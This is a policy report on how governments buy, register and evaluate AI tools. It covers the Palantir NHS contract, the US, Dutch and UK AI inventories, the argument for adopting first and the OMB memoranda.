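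The three years end in March 2027. MPs urged the government to leave then, and to build a replacement or find a British supplier, according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). They also wanted a costed exit plan by the end of 2026. In October the government would neither commit to leaving nor rule it out. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that a review had found switching providers in the remaining four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

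Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, objected that nobody had to switch suppliers in four months. If the NHS ended the contract, Palantir would have to provide up to 24 months of support while a successor took over, a period that would have run until March 2029.

On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would continue for two more years, also until 2029. *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Either route could have kept Palantir in place for the same length of time, but they differ in bargaining power. If ministers had used the break clause, Palantir would have spent those two years as a departing supplier. Under the extension it remains the current supplier, and Frith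 did not say whether it may bid for the next contract.

The timetable is also tight. The search for a new supplier will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months, ending between January and June 2029. A January finish would leave the NHS about two months to move a national data platform before the extension runs out, and a June finish would come after it has run out. The NHS may well need the next one-year option, or the transition support that Hegarty described. The final report of Imperial College London's independent review of the platform is due in 2029, probably too late to guide the choice.

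None of this makes the platform a bad purchase. Government assessors gave it a green rating in July 2025, and Frith's decision may be the best one a minister could make after inheriting the problem with four months to go. The contract's precautions were sensible and gave the NHS a date when it could leave. But a break clause is useful only if the buyer has an alternative ready by then, and preparing one costs money years before anybody knows whether it will be needed.

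### When access ends for other reasons

An agency can also lose a tool that works well. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

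Whoever is right about the law, the dispute was over the terms of use, not how well Claude did a particular office's work. Other parts of the government kept buying. In October, a month after the appeals ruling, GSA agreed to the 40 percent discount on Claude.

The second interruption was shorter and wider. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this and a series of other government interventions together amount to a licensing system. The order may have had good security reasons, but any office that relied on one of those models had to work without it for 19 days.

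The harm from such an interruption depends partly on whether the office ever stated its need. The benefits office that kept 500 test letters could run them through another company's model the same afternoon. If the old model got 460 right and the substitute 445, the manager would know to switch and to check its work a little more closely for a while. An office that had only handed out Claude accounts would have to ask each person what they had used them for, and couldn't tell whether the replacement did it as well. Access to several models, which GSA offers and Perschke recommends, is therefore much more useful to an office that can compare them.

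### The buyers' defence

Officials who negotiate these deals have a strong case that one buyer gets better terms than hundreds. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, told a webinar in August that fragmented buying leaves agencies with duplicate contracts, inconsistent conditions and less bargaining power. Black describes the same problem in Britain, where every department negotiates its own contracts and data protection terms with AI companies. He calls this wasteful and says it "leaves everyone exposed". A single negotiation can also settle matters that a small agency would miss. For instance, the new ChatGPT agreement includes GSA's own conditions for protecting government data.

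The savings are harder to judge because GSA's announcement does not explain how it calculated them. It puts the savings from the AI deals at about $1.4 billion, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. If GSA valued every account at its old price, the figure is too high, because agencies would not have bought that many. For example, suppose an agency would have paid for 500 ChatGPT licences but instead gave accounts to 5,000 people. Those accounts were worth $955,000 at the old price, but the agency saved only the $95,500 it would otherwise have spent.

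Tillipman argued in March that the deals had weakened the government's position, and that the leverage agencies had then "will not survive renewal". So far the renewals look better than she predicted. OpenAI and Anthropic offered discounts with no minimum order, which suggests that competition between them still protects the buyer. She may still be right, because a percentage discount does not fix the price. If the standard token rate rises, an agency paying half of it will also pay more, and neither GSA's nor OpenAI's announcement mentions a cap. The first large usage bills will be better evidence of the government's position than the renewal terms are.

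Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, saw the cheap year as a source of information because he expected suppliers to come to the renewal with figures for what each agency had used and what it had cost to provide. That would be better than guessing how many licences to buy, but each agency would still have to find out which of that use was worth paying for.

The other part of the defence is safety, because an approved tool keeps sensitive material out of personal accounts. A Thomson Reuters study found that 27 percent of government professionals had used AI tools their organisation had not approved, FedScoop reports. Supplying an approved tool does not end this. Black says many British civil servants still use ChatGPT on their personal phones. But it gives managers who ban personal accounts something to offer instead, and a cheap, plain chatbot is a reasonable purchase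 for that purpose.

The safety argument also implies that a promotional price is riskier than it looks. Over a year, staff who would never have opened a personal account get used to having a chatbot at work. If their agency then decides not to renew because of the cost, some of them will switch to chatbots on their phones. The agency would be under pressure to renew in order to prevent a problem that the cheap offer had made worse.

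## What governments know about the AI they already run

AI that arrives in a software renewal or a one-dollar offer may never go through an approval process, so a government can easily lose track of what it is running. The Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom have each tried to list their AI systems. Such a list helps an auditor or a member of the public if it records what each system is for, whether it delivers the expected benefit, and who is responsible for it.

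### The Dutch survey

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines how well the Dutch government spends public money, asked 70 organisations to list every AI system they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied. Its report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), counts 433 systems. The organisations were using 120 of them, were still experimenting with 167, and had ended 141. The status of the other five was unknown.

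Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5 percent, were in the public algorithm register the government opened in 2022. Many of the systems had already ended, though, and ministries had until the end of 2025 to publish those with a significant impact. But even if all 22 were in use, the register covered fewer than one in five of the systems running.

The organisations said they had a documented risk assessment for 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial. They had none for 81, and for the other 74 they did not know. Some of the missing assessments are understandable, since an early pilot may not yet have settled what data the system will use, but a third of the systems that the organisations themselves considered high-risk also had none. The court did not check the quality of the assessments.

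In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), organisations could not say whether 42 of the 120 AI systems in use (35 percent) were living up to expectations. The English summary offers two possible explanations, that nobody set goals in advance or that nobody knows whether the system met them, but doesn't give the frequency of each. The share was 72 percent among current experiments, which is to be expected because experiments are meant to find out whether a system works.

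The organisations could rate 83 percent of the systems they had abandoned, compared with 65 percent of those still running. Most of the abandoned systems were experiments, and stopping an experiment probably forces somebody to decide how it went, whereas a system in daily use can run for years without anyone having to make that judgement. The organisations rated 82 of the 141 abandoned systems as good as expected or better, and sometimes dropped these because they had nobody to develop them further.

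All of this is self-reported, and the organisations had a reason to play down risk, because the EU's AI Act places no extra obligations on systems in its "minimal risk" category. Three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints classed it as minimal, limited and high risk respectively, though they may have been using it for different purposes, which would justify different answers. The court also left out military and national security systems, and civil servants' use of ChatGPT on personal accounts. One organisation worried that it had AI it did not know about, because suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software.

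### What happened to the Dutch register

The register grew from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by September, according to a letter to parliament from the junior interior minister (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). This total isn't comparable with the court's 433 systems, because the register also covers other levels of government and can include algorithms that aren't AI. The climate ministry (Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei) told parliament in 2025 that the register had no entries from the organisations under it.

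The junior minister decided not to make registration a legal duty for now. He preferred to turn the government's guidance on algorithms into a standard that an independent auditor could check, and he asked the government's internal auditors to test whether the register was complete and accurate. That test would be far more informative than the number of entries, because a register can grow by 325 entries in eight months and still omit the systems that matter most.

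The Court of Audit's examination of iTrechter, a system in which the police apply profiles to personal data, found problems that a register entry would not have shown, even one with a well-written purpose. The police had never carried out a data protection impact assessment for the system, according to the court's June 2026 answers to MPs, which the lower house of parliament published as *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Every profile the court examined had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data or why a less intrusive method would not do. They justified the characteristics in each profile with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

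### The American inventories

A 2020 executive order required US agencies to list their uses of AI, and a 2022 law made the requirement statutory. The Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compares the lists from 2023 and 2024. At 11 agencies, the number of listed uses rose from 571 to 1,110. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282, almost half of the total increase.

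Of those 282 entries, 84 recorded only a need, with a purpose and some requirements, and agencies were still buying or building another 75. Although the form starts with the need, an agency that already has a chatbot can write down a need for it afterwards. Sixty-one percent of the generative AI entries were for internal support, which includes better written communications and quicker access to information, and almost any chatbot would meet needs that broad.

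The totals also depend on the reporting rules. NASA listed generative AI uses in 2023 but none in 2024. Its officials attributed a drop in its overall total to a clearer definition of research, which agencies don't have to report. A year later, NASA was among the five agencies with the most entries.

The 2025 inventories contain more than 3,600 entries from 41 agencies, 69 percent more than in 2024, according to Brookings. But the number of entries is a poor measure of AI use. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses of AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out. Some listed the same tool once for each office and did not always describe its risk the same way.

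Tools are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Several agencies don't give their entries a permanent number, and the government-wide lists for 2023 and 2024 left such numbers out. By comparing agencies and names, Brookings matched a little over 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 total. The other tools may have been retired or renamed, or may be missing for some other reason. So a reader often can't find out a year later whether a pilot listed in 2024 worked.

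Agencies must also report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and how people can appeal for "high-impact" uses, such as those that affect people's access to benefits. In 2025 there were 445 high-impact entries, and more than 85 percent of those already in operation lacked some of the required information. People outside an agency can't tell whether the safeguards are missing or the agency only failed to report them.

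Brookings found that one Justice Department office had listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another had apparently listed the same tool as not high-impact. People have linked PATTERN to decisions about early release from prison, but the inventory gave no further details of how the department limits its risks.

The Defense Department is exempt from the public AI inventory, so the inventory omits GenAI.mil, the biggest American case of adopting AI before deciding what it is for. Nobody can use the inventory to find out what GenAI.mil's three million potential users are supposed to do with it. The exemption makes sense for weapons and intelligence, but it is harder to defend for award nominations and emails.

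### The British records

The United Kingdom publishes a separate record for each tool, using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The government made this form compulsory for central departments in 2024. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the process it replaced, the alternatives the team considered, and the senior official responsible. Of the three lists, this one is closest to what a government that starts from need would want to know.

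Even an incomplete record is useful because readers can see which fields contain little information. From such records, outsiders can tell that Whitemail has no published accuracy figures and that the Assist team listed no option without AI.

By 23 November 2026 there were 157 records. Nobody has published a count of the tools that ought to have one, so 157 could be most of them or a small fraction. The standard applies to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people, though departments can withhold details for reasons such as national security. The Ministry of Justice was still working on the record for Justice Transcribe, its note-taking tool for probation officers. Probation records can affect whether someone goes back to prison, so this is the kind of tool the standard covers.

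The records also don't give an overview of which AI models departments use, and a minister has told Parliament that the government does not track this centrally. Most of the time this may not matter much, but it would matter a great deal if Britain faced an interruption like the 19-day withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Ministers would have to ask every department which services had stopped working. The Cabinet Office plans a central repository, which could show which services were affected if it records the model behind each tool and the services that depend on it.

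| List | What the system is for | Whether it delivers | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch survey, 2024 | Short description, too vague to classify for 12 systems | Organisations' own rating, unknown for 42 of the 120 in use | Not in the published results, which show only who developed the systems |
| US inventories | One entry per use, in very uneven detail | Expected benefits | The agency's chief AI officer tracks high-impact uses |
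| UK records | Purpose, previous process and alternatives | Expected benefit, with evidence if the team supplies it | A senior official, identified by role |

Purpose is the easiest of the three to record because a team can describe it without collecting data. Results are harder because the lists can include them only if someone has measured them.

### Two hundred examples from many countries

The OECD's review of 200 examples covers many more countries than the Dutch and American lists, but in less detail. It describes governments' efforts so far as "limited and not systematic", with tools added piecemeal and often no arrangement for learning from them. The two national lists fit that description. The Dutch organisations had more experiments than systems in use, and over half of the generative AI entries that GAO counted had not reached the testing stage.

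The OECD collected its examples from desk research, meetings with officials and its own databases, and warns that the results do not apply to government AI in general. Officials tend to put forward projects they are proud of, which would make government AI look better than it is. They may also stop thinking of a system as AI once it has become routine, which the OECD suggests could affect fields where such systems have a long history, such as tax administration. The examples would then leave out many of the tools that have lasted, making government AI look more experimental than it is.

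The OECD compared its sample with a European database of nearly 1,500 uses of AI and a Latin American one of about 700, and found a similar spread across the functions of government. That similarity is reassuring about the spread, but it is weaker evidence of how many of the tools work, because these databases depend on what governments choose to make public.

### One entry, thousands of uses

A register of use cases works well for a tool like Extract, which turns old planning maps into data, because the entry describes one task that an auditor can test. A general assistant has no single task, so its entry can only be something like "helps staff draft and summarise documents".

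Suppose the imagined benefits office has 200 caseworkers who each make ten requests to a chatbot every working day. Over 220 days, that comes to 440,000 requests a year. Most are harmless, such as shortening an email, but suppose 2 percent ask for a summary of a claimant's medical evidence before the caseworker makes a decision. That is 8,800 summaries a year that could affect whether people get their money. A tool bought to summarise medical evidence would have its own entry, with a purpose, an assessment and somebody responsible, but when caseworkers use the chatbot for this, the work falls under an entry about drafting documents.

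The chatbot is much harder to audit than the purpose-built tool. For the tool, an auditor could draw 500 summaries at random and compare them with the original evidence. For the chatbot, she would first have to find the summaries. Only about 20 in every 1,000 requests would be for summaries, so she would have to go through around 25,000 requests to find 500. She can do this only if the office kept the requests and the replies.

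**Freedom of information** has a similar problem. An official asked whether the office uses AI in medical decisions may honestly answer "no" after checking the register. A request for the summaries themselves could be refused on cost. In Britain, a central government department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, equivalent to 24 hours of work under the rules. Reading 440,000 prompts at ten seconds each would take more than 1,200 hours. A keyword search would be much quicker but would miss any prompt where a caseworker pasted in a letter and typed only "summarise this".

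Appeals are least effective when claimants don't know that a chatbot summarised their evidence. Suppose the chatbot leaves out the second page of a consultant's letter, which explains why the claimant can't stand for long. The caseworker refuses the claim, and the decision letter doesn't mention AI. If the claimant appeals, a tribunal that reads the original letter may well correct the mistake. But many people don't appeal, and her success wouldn't help them. The office could find every claim handled by a listed tool and check them all for the same fault, but it has no list of the claims the chatbot handled.

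For nearly all of the 440,000 requests, it is enough that the official who signs a decision is responsible for it, whichever tool helped. Nobody registers a word processor or a search engine, and a register of these requests would be useless. The official's responsibility is not enough for the 8,800, because a fault in a shared chatbot can repeat across the whole office. Caseworkers have always skimmed long letters, and some have always missed the second page, but each caseworker's mistakes affect only her own cases.

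The boundary between the two groups depends on how the rules define influence. In 2024 US agencies had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" certain outcomes. In 2025 the test became whether the AI's output is "the principal basis" for the outcome. Brookings found 32 entries that lost their flag between the two years, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. Agencies cited the change in the test for more than half of the 32. A medical summary would probably have been flagged under the older test, but it would probably not count as high-impact under the newer one because the caseworker still makes the decision.

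An office could deal with most of this at little expense. It could list the chatbot once as office equipment and add a separate entry whenever staff regularly use it for decisions about named people. To find out when that happens, it could take a sample of requests every few months, remove claimants' details, and sort the requests by task, using a language model for much of the sorting. Staff may see this as surveillance and go back to using chatbots on their own phones, which the register would not cover.

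Caseworkers could also add a line to the case file whenever a chatbot summary informed a decision. This would take a few seconds and give the auditor, the claimant and the tribunal a record to look for. But caseworkers would have little reason to add the line if people read it only when something had gone wrong.

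## The case for adopting first, and the replies to it

Chatbots are hard to register because people use them for so many things, but supporters give that variety as their main reason for handing them out, since nobody could have listed the uses in advance. They add that waiting has drawbacks, that staff already use unapproved tools, that shared infrastructure should come before individual uses, and that AI improves too fast for evaluators to keep up. Some of these arguments are very strong for a tool that drafts an office's own documents but quite weak for one that helps decide a benefit claim.

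### Uses that only users can find

Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton business school, is a prominent advocate of learning by use. In *Making AI Work*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he writes that "nobody has special information about how to best use AI at your company", and that even the companies that make the models don't know. Experienced workers are best placed to find out, because they can tell by trial and error whether the output is good. A ministry would therefore do better to ask them for use cases than to ask headquarters.

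The history of electricity in factories seems to bear him out. Electricity supplied less than a tenth of the power in American manufacturing in 1900 and almost 80 percent by 1930. A business case for electric motors written in 1900 would probably have been about fuel, and it would have shown very little saving, because energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, as Damron notes in *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025). The big gains came from moving the machines. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove the machines through long shafts and belts, so they had to stand wherever the belts could reach. Once each machine had its own motor, owners could line the machines up in the order of the work. That saved a lot of carrying, which had taken more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill.

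But the motors did little by themselves. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe how owners at first often added them to the existing plant, with each motor turning a shaft for a group of machines. Manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, as owners built new factories designed around electric power. Many of those who had waited had good reason, since scrapping a serviceable plant didn't pay until electricity became cheaper and money for new buildings was available. Some expected benefits never came. Damron found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified raised their output and productivity relative to the rest, but did not use the new flexibility to run night shifts or make better products.

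Mollick accepts that somebody has to redesign the work. He reports that use of official chatbots usually levels off at about 20 percent of workers, with small gains, even though over 40 percent of workers admit to using AI. Many hide it because they fear punishment, extra work or redundancies. Others will never explore and "just want clear use cases and products". He proposes a "lab" of enthusiastic staff who collect discoveries, turn them into products and measure the results. So he also wants a list of use cases, but one drawn up after people have had the tool for a while.

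Collecting the discoveries matters a great deal. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 letters the imagined benefits office receives each week are in languages nobody there reads, and its 200 caseworkers share them evenly. A caseworker who discovers that the chatbot can translate them will see one such letter every four weeks. If she tells nobody, the office will answer only one in 200 of them. An office that just hands out accounts and counts log-ins has no way to find out that the chatbot could translate the other 199.

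### Two offices in Brasília

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a Brazilian office where access to AI alone had achieved little. The office handled disciplinary cases for the Federal District's health department. Anyone there could open a free chatbot in a browser, but few used one for work. Many of the staff had trained in health but had to write legal documents.

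Gomes blamed a lack of training and designed a 20-hour course on how the models work, how to write requests and how to protect personal data. Staff then used a chatbot loaded with ten legal texts, and removed names and case numbers from their questions. Between 2023 and 2024 the average time to process a case fell from 17.9 days to 14.7, or 18 percent. Gomes then moved to an office that checks contracts and spending for the economic development department. Between 2024 and 2025 that office's average processing time fell from 34 days to 17, and its output of technical reports rose from 66 to 122.

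These are official records, but they compare each office only with itself a year earlier. Gomes discloses that he invented the method, taught the course and managed both offices. He took charge of each office as it adopted the method and reorganised its workflows, so he accepts that he cannot separate the effect of the training from those changes. The first office also handled a tenth fewer cases in 2024, which could shorten a queue without any AI. The time for one type of case fell from 17.8 days to 0.8, which faster drafting seems unlikely to explain.

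The second office is better evidence, because its time halved while its caseload rose from 256 to 336. Even there, 2024 is a poor baseline. The office wrote about 82 technical reports in 2023 and 122 in 2025, a rise of about half, which is well below the 85 percent that Gomes reports.

The study makes it plausible that trained staff can work faster with free tools, but it can't show that a lack of training was the main barrier. Showing that would require a comparison with offices that had the chatbot but no course. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, offers some support for the idea. Among respondents in workplaces with little AI education, 45 percent said not knowing where to start limited their use. Where training was compulsory but felt like an afterthought, a third still gave that reason.

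Gomes's offices are closer to need-first than to adoption-first, despite the free tools. He began with an overloaded team, and in the second office he chose three tasks for AI: drafting technical reports, summarising long documents, and correcting and standardising text.

### What waiting costs

Officials who ask for proof before adopting AI often overlook what governments can lose while waiting for it. The OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* lists "risks of inaction" alongside ethical and operational risks. Governments that delay may miss out on savings, fall further behind private companies, and lose the ability to regulate a technology they hardly use. The OECD also thinks fear of getting AI wrong can stop even low-risk projects.

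Large and Wain (2026), in *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, report that 826,609 people are waiting for a decision on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, up from 317,216 in April 2019. They also report that spending on staff and other inputs to British public services rose by almost 25 percent between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by only 14 percent. Without reform, they expect "spiralling costs, failing systems and collapsing trust".

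Waiting to adopt a tool causes delays that a manager can estimate. Suppose the drafting tool in the benefits office works as hoped. If everyone got it at once, the office would clear its backlog of unanswered letters in about 29 weeks. If half the teams tried it for eight weeks first, clearing the backlog would take about 35 weeks, so testing the tool would keep claimants waiting six weeks longer. If the office also spent three months getting approval before the trial, clearing the backlog would take about 55 weeks. Most of the delay comes from the period when nobody is using the tool, which is a good argument for starting trials quickly but a much weaker one for skipping them.

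Large and Wain want the government to rebuild services around digital identity, shared platforms and live data, not to put a chatbot on every desk. They write that this is "not about bolting new technology onto crumbling foundations". The queues they describe result from a failure to reform, and a department could give every official a chatbot licence without shortening any of them.

The OECD is mainly worried about losing uses with high benefit and low risk, and a department can identify those only by examining each use. The same chapter warns that a well-known failure in one AI system can reduce trust in others, and that people forgive human errors more readily than an algorithm's. A rushed launch that goes wrong can therefore delay later projects, including good ones.

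### Staff who are already using it

In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to put sensitive information into generative AI tools, which many were already using. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes, but a government takes months or years to write the rules. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) call this gap "speed asymmetry" in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*. The Australian government says on the website of its AI service, GovAI, that many staff already use public AI tools in their private lives, so it offers something similar in a "secure, government-managed environment".

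Surveys find that unsanctioned AI use is common, but their estimates vary. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), which argues that bans push the practice out of sight, cites Thomson Reuters figures of 27 percent for government professionals and 34 percent across all industries. KPMG in Canada's *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools. Public First found that 64 percent used personal logins and 70 percent used AI without their manager's knowledge, but its figures cover only enthusiastic users in badly equipped workplaces. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71 percent of UK employees have used an unapproved tool at work. Most of these publishers and sponsors sell approved AI tools or advice on them, so they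 have an interest in the problem looking large.

Supplying a safe tool helps less than one might expect. Deel, a payroll company, cites a 2026 Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, in which 88 percent of employees whose employer provided an AI tool also used a personal one for work. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* likewise warns that authorised tools in government do not eliminate unauthorised ones. Quality may be one reason. TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* reports from another survey that companies are providing AI, but not the AI that workers want. The approved tool may still keep sensitive work off personal accounts. The 88 percent would include someone who summarises case files on the official tool and polishes a public presentation on a personal account, which does little harm.

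This argument for adopting first contains a use case, because keeping sensitive material out of public chatbots is a stated need, and a department can check whether it has met it. Deel also cites Verizon, which measured the use of personal AI accounts from network traffic, and a department could do the same before and after supplying its own tool. The need justifies a secure general chatbot roughly as good as the ones people have at home, but not usage targets. Nor does it justify connecting the chatbot to decisions about the public, since a summary that leaves out a page of medical evidence does the same harm whichever account produced it.

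### Building the platform before the uses

Jack Perschke of Great Wave AI thinks departments are wrong to start with a use case. He told Bowie that a department that does so hires a large consultancy that knows no more about applying AI than its own staff, then needs a second round of funding and several years to get one use working. He wants shared infrastructure first, an "agent orchestration" layer that would spread the cost over many uses.

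The arithmetic can easily favour him. Suppose each separate build costs £1 million, while a shared platform costs £4 million plus £200,000 for each use. Ten uses would cost £10 million built separately and £6 million on the platform. Five uses would cost the same either way, and three would cost £3 million built separately and £4.6 million on the platform. On these figures, the department needs good reason to expect at least five uses before it builds the platform, but it does not need to know every use in advance.

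Electricity had a similar problem. Damron found that factories near a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, though the effect disappeared beyond about 30 kilometres, so a mill owner further away could have a good use for electricity and no supply. But the Southern Power Company sought out customers with a clear need for power, investing in southern cotton mills from 1905 to win their business.

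Australia is trying a version of this. The Australian Department of Finance (2025) announced that GovAI would combine a choice of models from different suppliers, a library of use cases, and a chatbot for all public servants. The library is sensible because agencies can look up what others have tried before paying for their own version. A senior official whom Bowie calls David Black says the French state already has its own AI system, Albert, integrated with public sector IT.

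A platform of this kind makes it easier to change models, but it doesn't fix the data. If two old systems hold different addresses for the same claimant, no orchestration layer can determine which is correct. One senior figure described data in the civil service to Bowie as "an absolute rat's nest of practice". Ruth Kelly of the National Audit Office would repair the old systems first. Those repairs are also infrastructure, and they would be useful even if the AI disappoints.

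### Evaluations that go out of date

In an interview with Sana, an AI company, Mollick said there "really has not been a lot of slowdown" in AI's improvement. Government evaluators struggle to match that pace. The Government Digital Service published the results of its Copilot experiment about five months after the experiment ended, and the Department for Work and Pensions took about ten months. By then the software had changed, so a manager could reasonably ignore a finding that it was bad at spreadsheets.

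Mollick himself has a good reply. He advises organisations to build their own benchmarks from the tasks they do, and to rerun them whenever a new model appears. He also suggests building something that doesn't work yet and trying each new model in it until one succeeds. The benefits office could do both with the 500 old letters it kept back. Agreeing the correct reply to each might take 15 minutes, or 125 hours in all. The office could reuse those replies for every new model and would only need a new score. Marking a model's drafts against them, at three minutes each, would take 25 hours, less than a week of one person's time.

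Mollick thinks "vibes alone" are enough for some complex benchmarks. A company may accept that, but a government department would have trouble defending it to an auditor.

Other findings don't depend on the model, such as how many letters come from people who only want to know whether their claim has arrived, or what staff do with the time they save. Rapid progress can also be a reason to wait, because a tool that barely works this year may work well next year at a lower price. It is a strong argument against a long contract, which commits a department to one supplier while the alternatives improve.

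### Who notices the mistakes

Adopting first works best when the tool is cheap, the department can withdraw it within weeks, its output stays inside the office, and its user can tell a good answer from a bad one. The infantry corporal who wrote his company's procedures on GenAI.mil met all these conditions. Making him write a business case would have been a greater burden than any mistake he was likely to make. Australia's plan divides its tools along similar lines. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools* describes a basic secure chatbot for every public servant, public tools that agencies may allow for less sensitive information, and custom tools for specific workflows.

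Learning by trial and error is harder to rely on for decisions about individuals, because it depends on somebody noticing the error. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim after reading a bad summary may never find out, and the claimant may not know there was a summary. Human review protects people less than it seems to. The OECD points out that an official who wrongly overrules an AI system looks doubly responsible, and that some governments' systems require a written justification for disagreeing. This makes agreeing with the system less work and less risky for the official.

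Some harms fall entirely on people the staff do not see. The OECD describes how Norway automated child benefit so that most families received it without applying. The rest, who were disproportionately people with low incomes, had to apply by hand. Staff who learned about the system by using it would have seen it work nearly every time.

Public chatbots, such as the one New York offered to business owners, have the same weakness. People ask a government chatbot about the law because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice when it is wrong. The department therefore has to test the chatbot before launch, with questions whose answers it knows.

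### Evidence that would settle it

A government could test quite cheaply whether managers can list the uses in advance. Before handing out a chatbot, it would ask the managers of 40 offices to write down the uses they expect, then put the lists away. It would choose 20 of the offices at random to get the chatbot immediately, and the other 20 would get it a year later. Every three months the first group would report what staff use it for, and researchers would check the reports against a sample of the requests staff made to the chatbot.

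Suppose staff try 60 uses and 15 are still going after a year. If managers had listed 11 of those 15 in advance, planning would have found most of the lasting uses, and the government could ask whether the other four were worth the licences and the time spent on the 45 that faded. If managers had listed only three, Mollick's argument would look very strong. Either way, comparing these offices with those still waiting for AI would show whether it helped staff answer letters faster or with fewer errors. Damron similarly followed cotton mills over two decades and compared those that had electrified with those that had not. But the mills chose when to switch, a problem the government could avoid by drawing lots to decide which offices adopt AI first.

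The government could also send half of the first 20 offices on a course like the one in Brasília, which would separate the effect of training from that of access. With ten offices in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, so a bigger government should include more offices.

Someone could test how quickly evaluations go out of date by repeating the four tasks that the Department for Business and Trade timed in its Copilot study. If a newer model reversed most of the results, that kind of study would need rerunning every year. Publishing the cost of each new use after the platform opens, including any work on the data, would help test Perschke's claim.

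Australia is well placed to run the first of these experiments because GovAI planned to release its chatbot in stages, with user testing along the way. In its early trial, GovAI asked for feedback through "pulse checks" and design sessions, which can show whether staff like the chatbot. But to learn which uses last, it would have to ask the same offices a year later what they still do with the chatbot.

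## Rules that ask for a purpose and a benefit before deployment

Governments do not have to wait for such experiments before deciding what officials must write down when they introduce an AI tool. The United States, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom already have rules or guidance on this. Under these, officials have the most to do when AI helps decide what happens to a particular person, and far less when they hand out a general AI office assistant.

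### The American memoranda

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, issued two memoranda on AI, M-25-21 on how agencies use it and M-25-22 on how they buy it. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". OMB wanted fewer obstacles as well as safeguards.

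The safeguards in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to services. *Memo 25-21* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, lists 15 kinds of use, including deciding benefit claims and managing federal employees' performance, that count as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular tool does not.

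An agency must test a high-impact tool and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. Officials record the tool's purpose, its costs, its likely effects on civil rights, and its expected benefit compared with the existing process. They can support the expected benefit with figures or with "qualitative analysis", so a well-written paragraph may be enough. They don't have to compare the tool with any other new option. In the imagined benefits office, a drafting tool that improved on the current way of answering letters would pass, even if a text message to claimants would have worked better.

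A colleague who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment but can only comment. The official who accepts the risk sees the comments and may sign anyway. The agency's chief AI officer can rule that a tool is high-impact or waive a requirement, but must also promote AI adoption across the agency. The agency must stop using any high-impact tool that does not meet the requirements.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, but OMB set no maximum scale or duration. Many other tools are not covered because a person makes the final decision. For example, Pentagon staff use GenAI.mil to draft performance reviews, but a supervisor who signs a drafted review of a civilian employee can say that the judgement was hers. Agencies also apply the test differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement marked tools as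 not high-impact when their output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, marked such tools as high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met these requirements. In the 2025 inventories, more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, but agencies may have filled some of the gaps since. Only about one in eight inventory entries was high-impact, and M-25-21 does not require an impact assessment for the rest.

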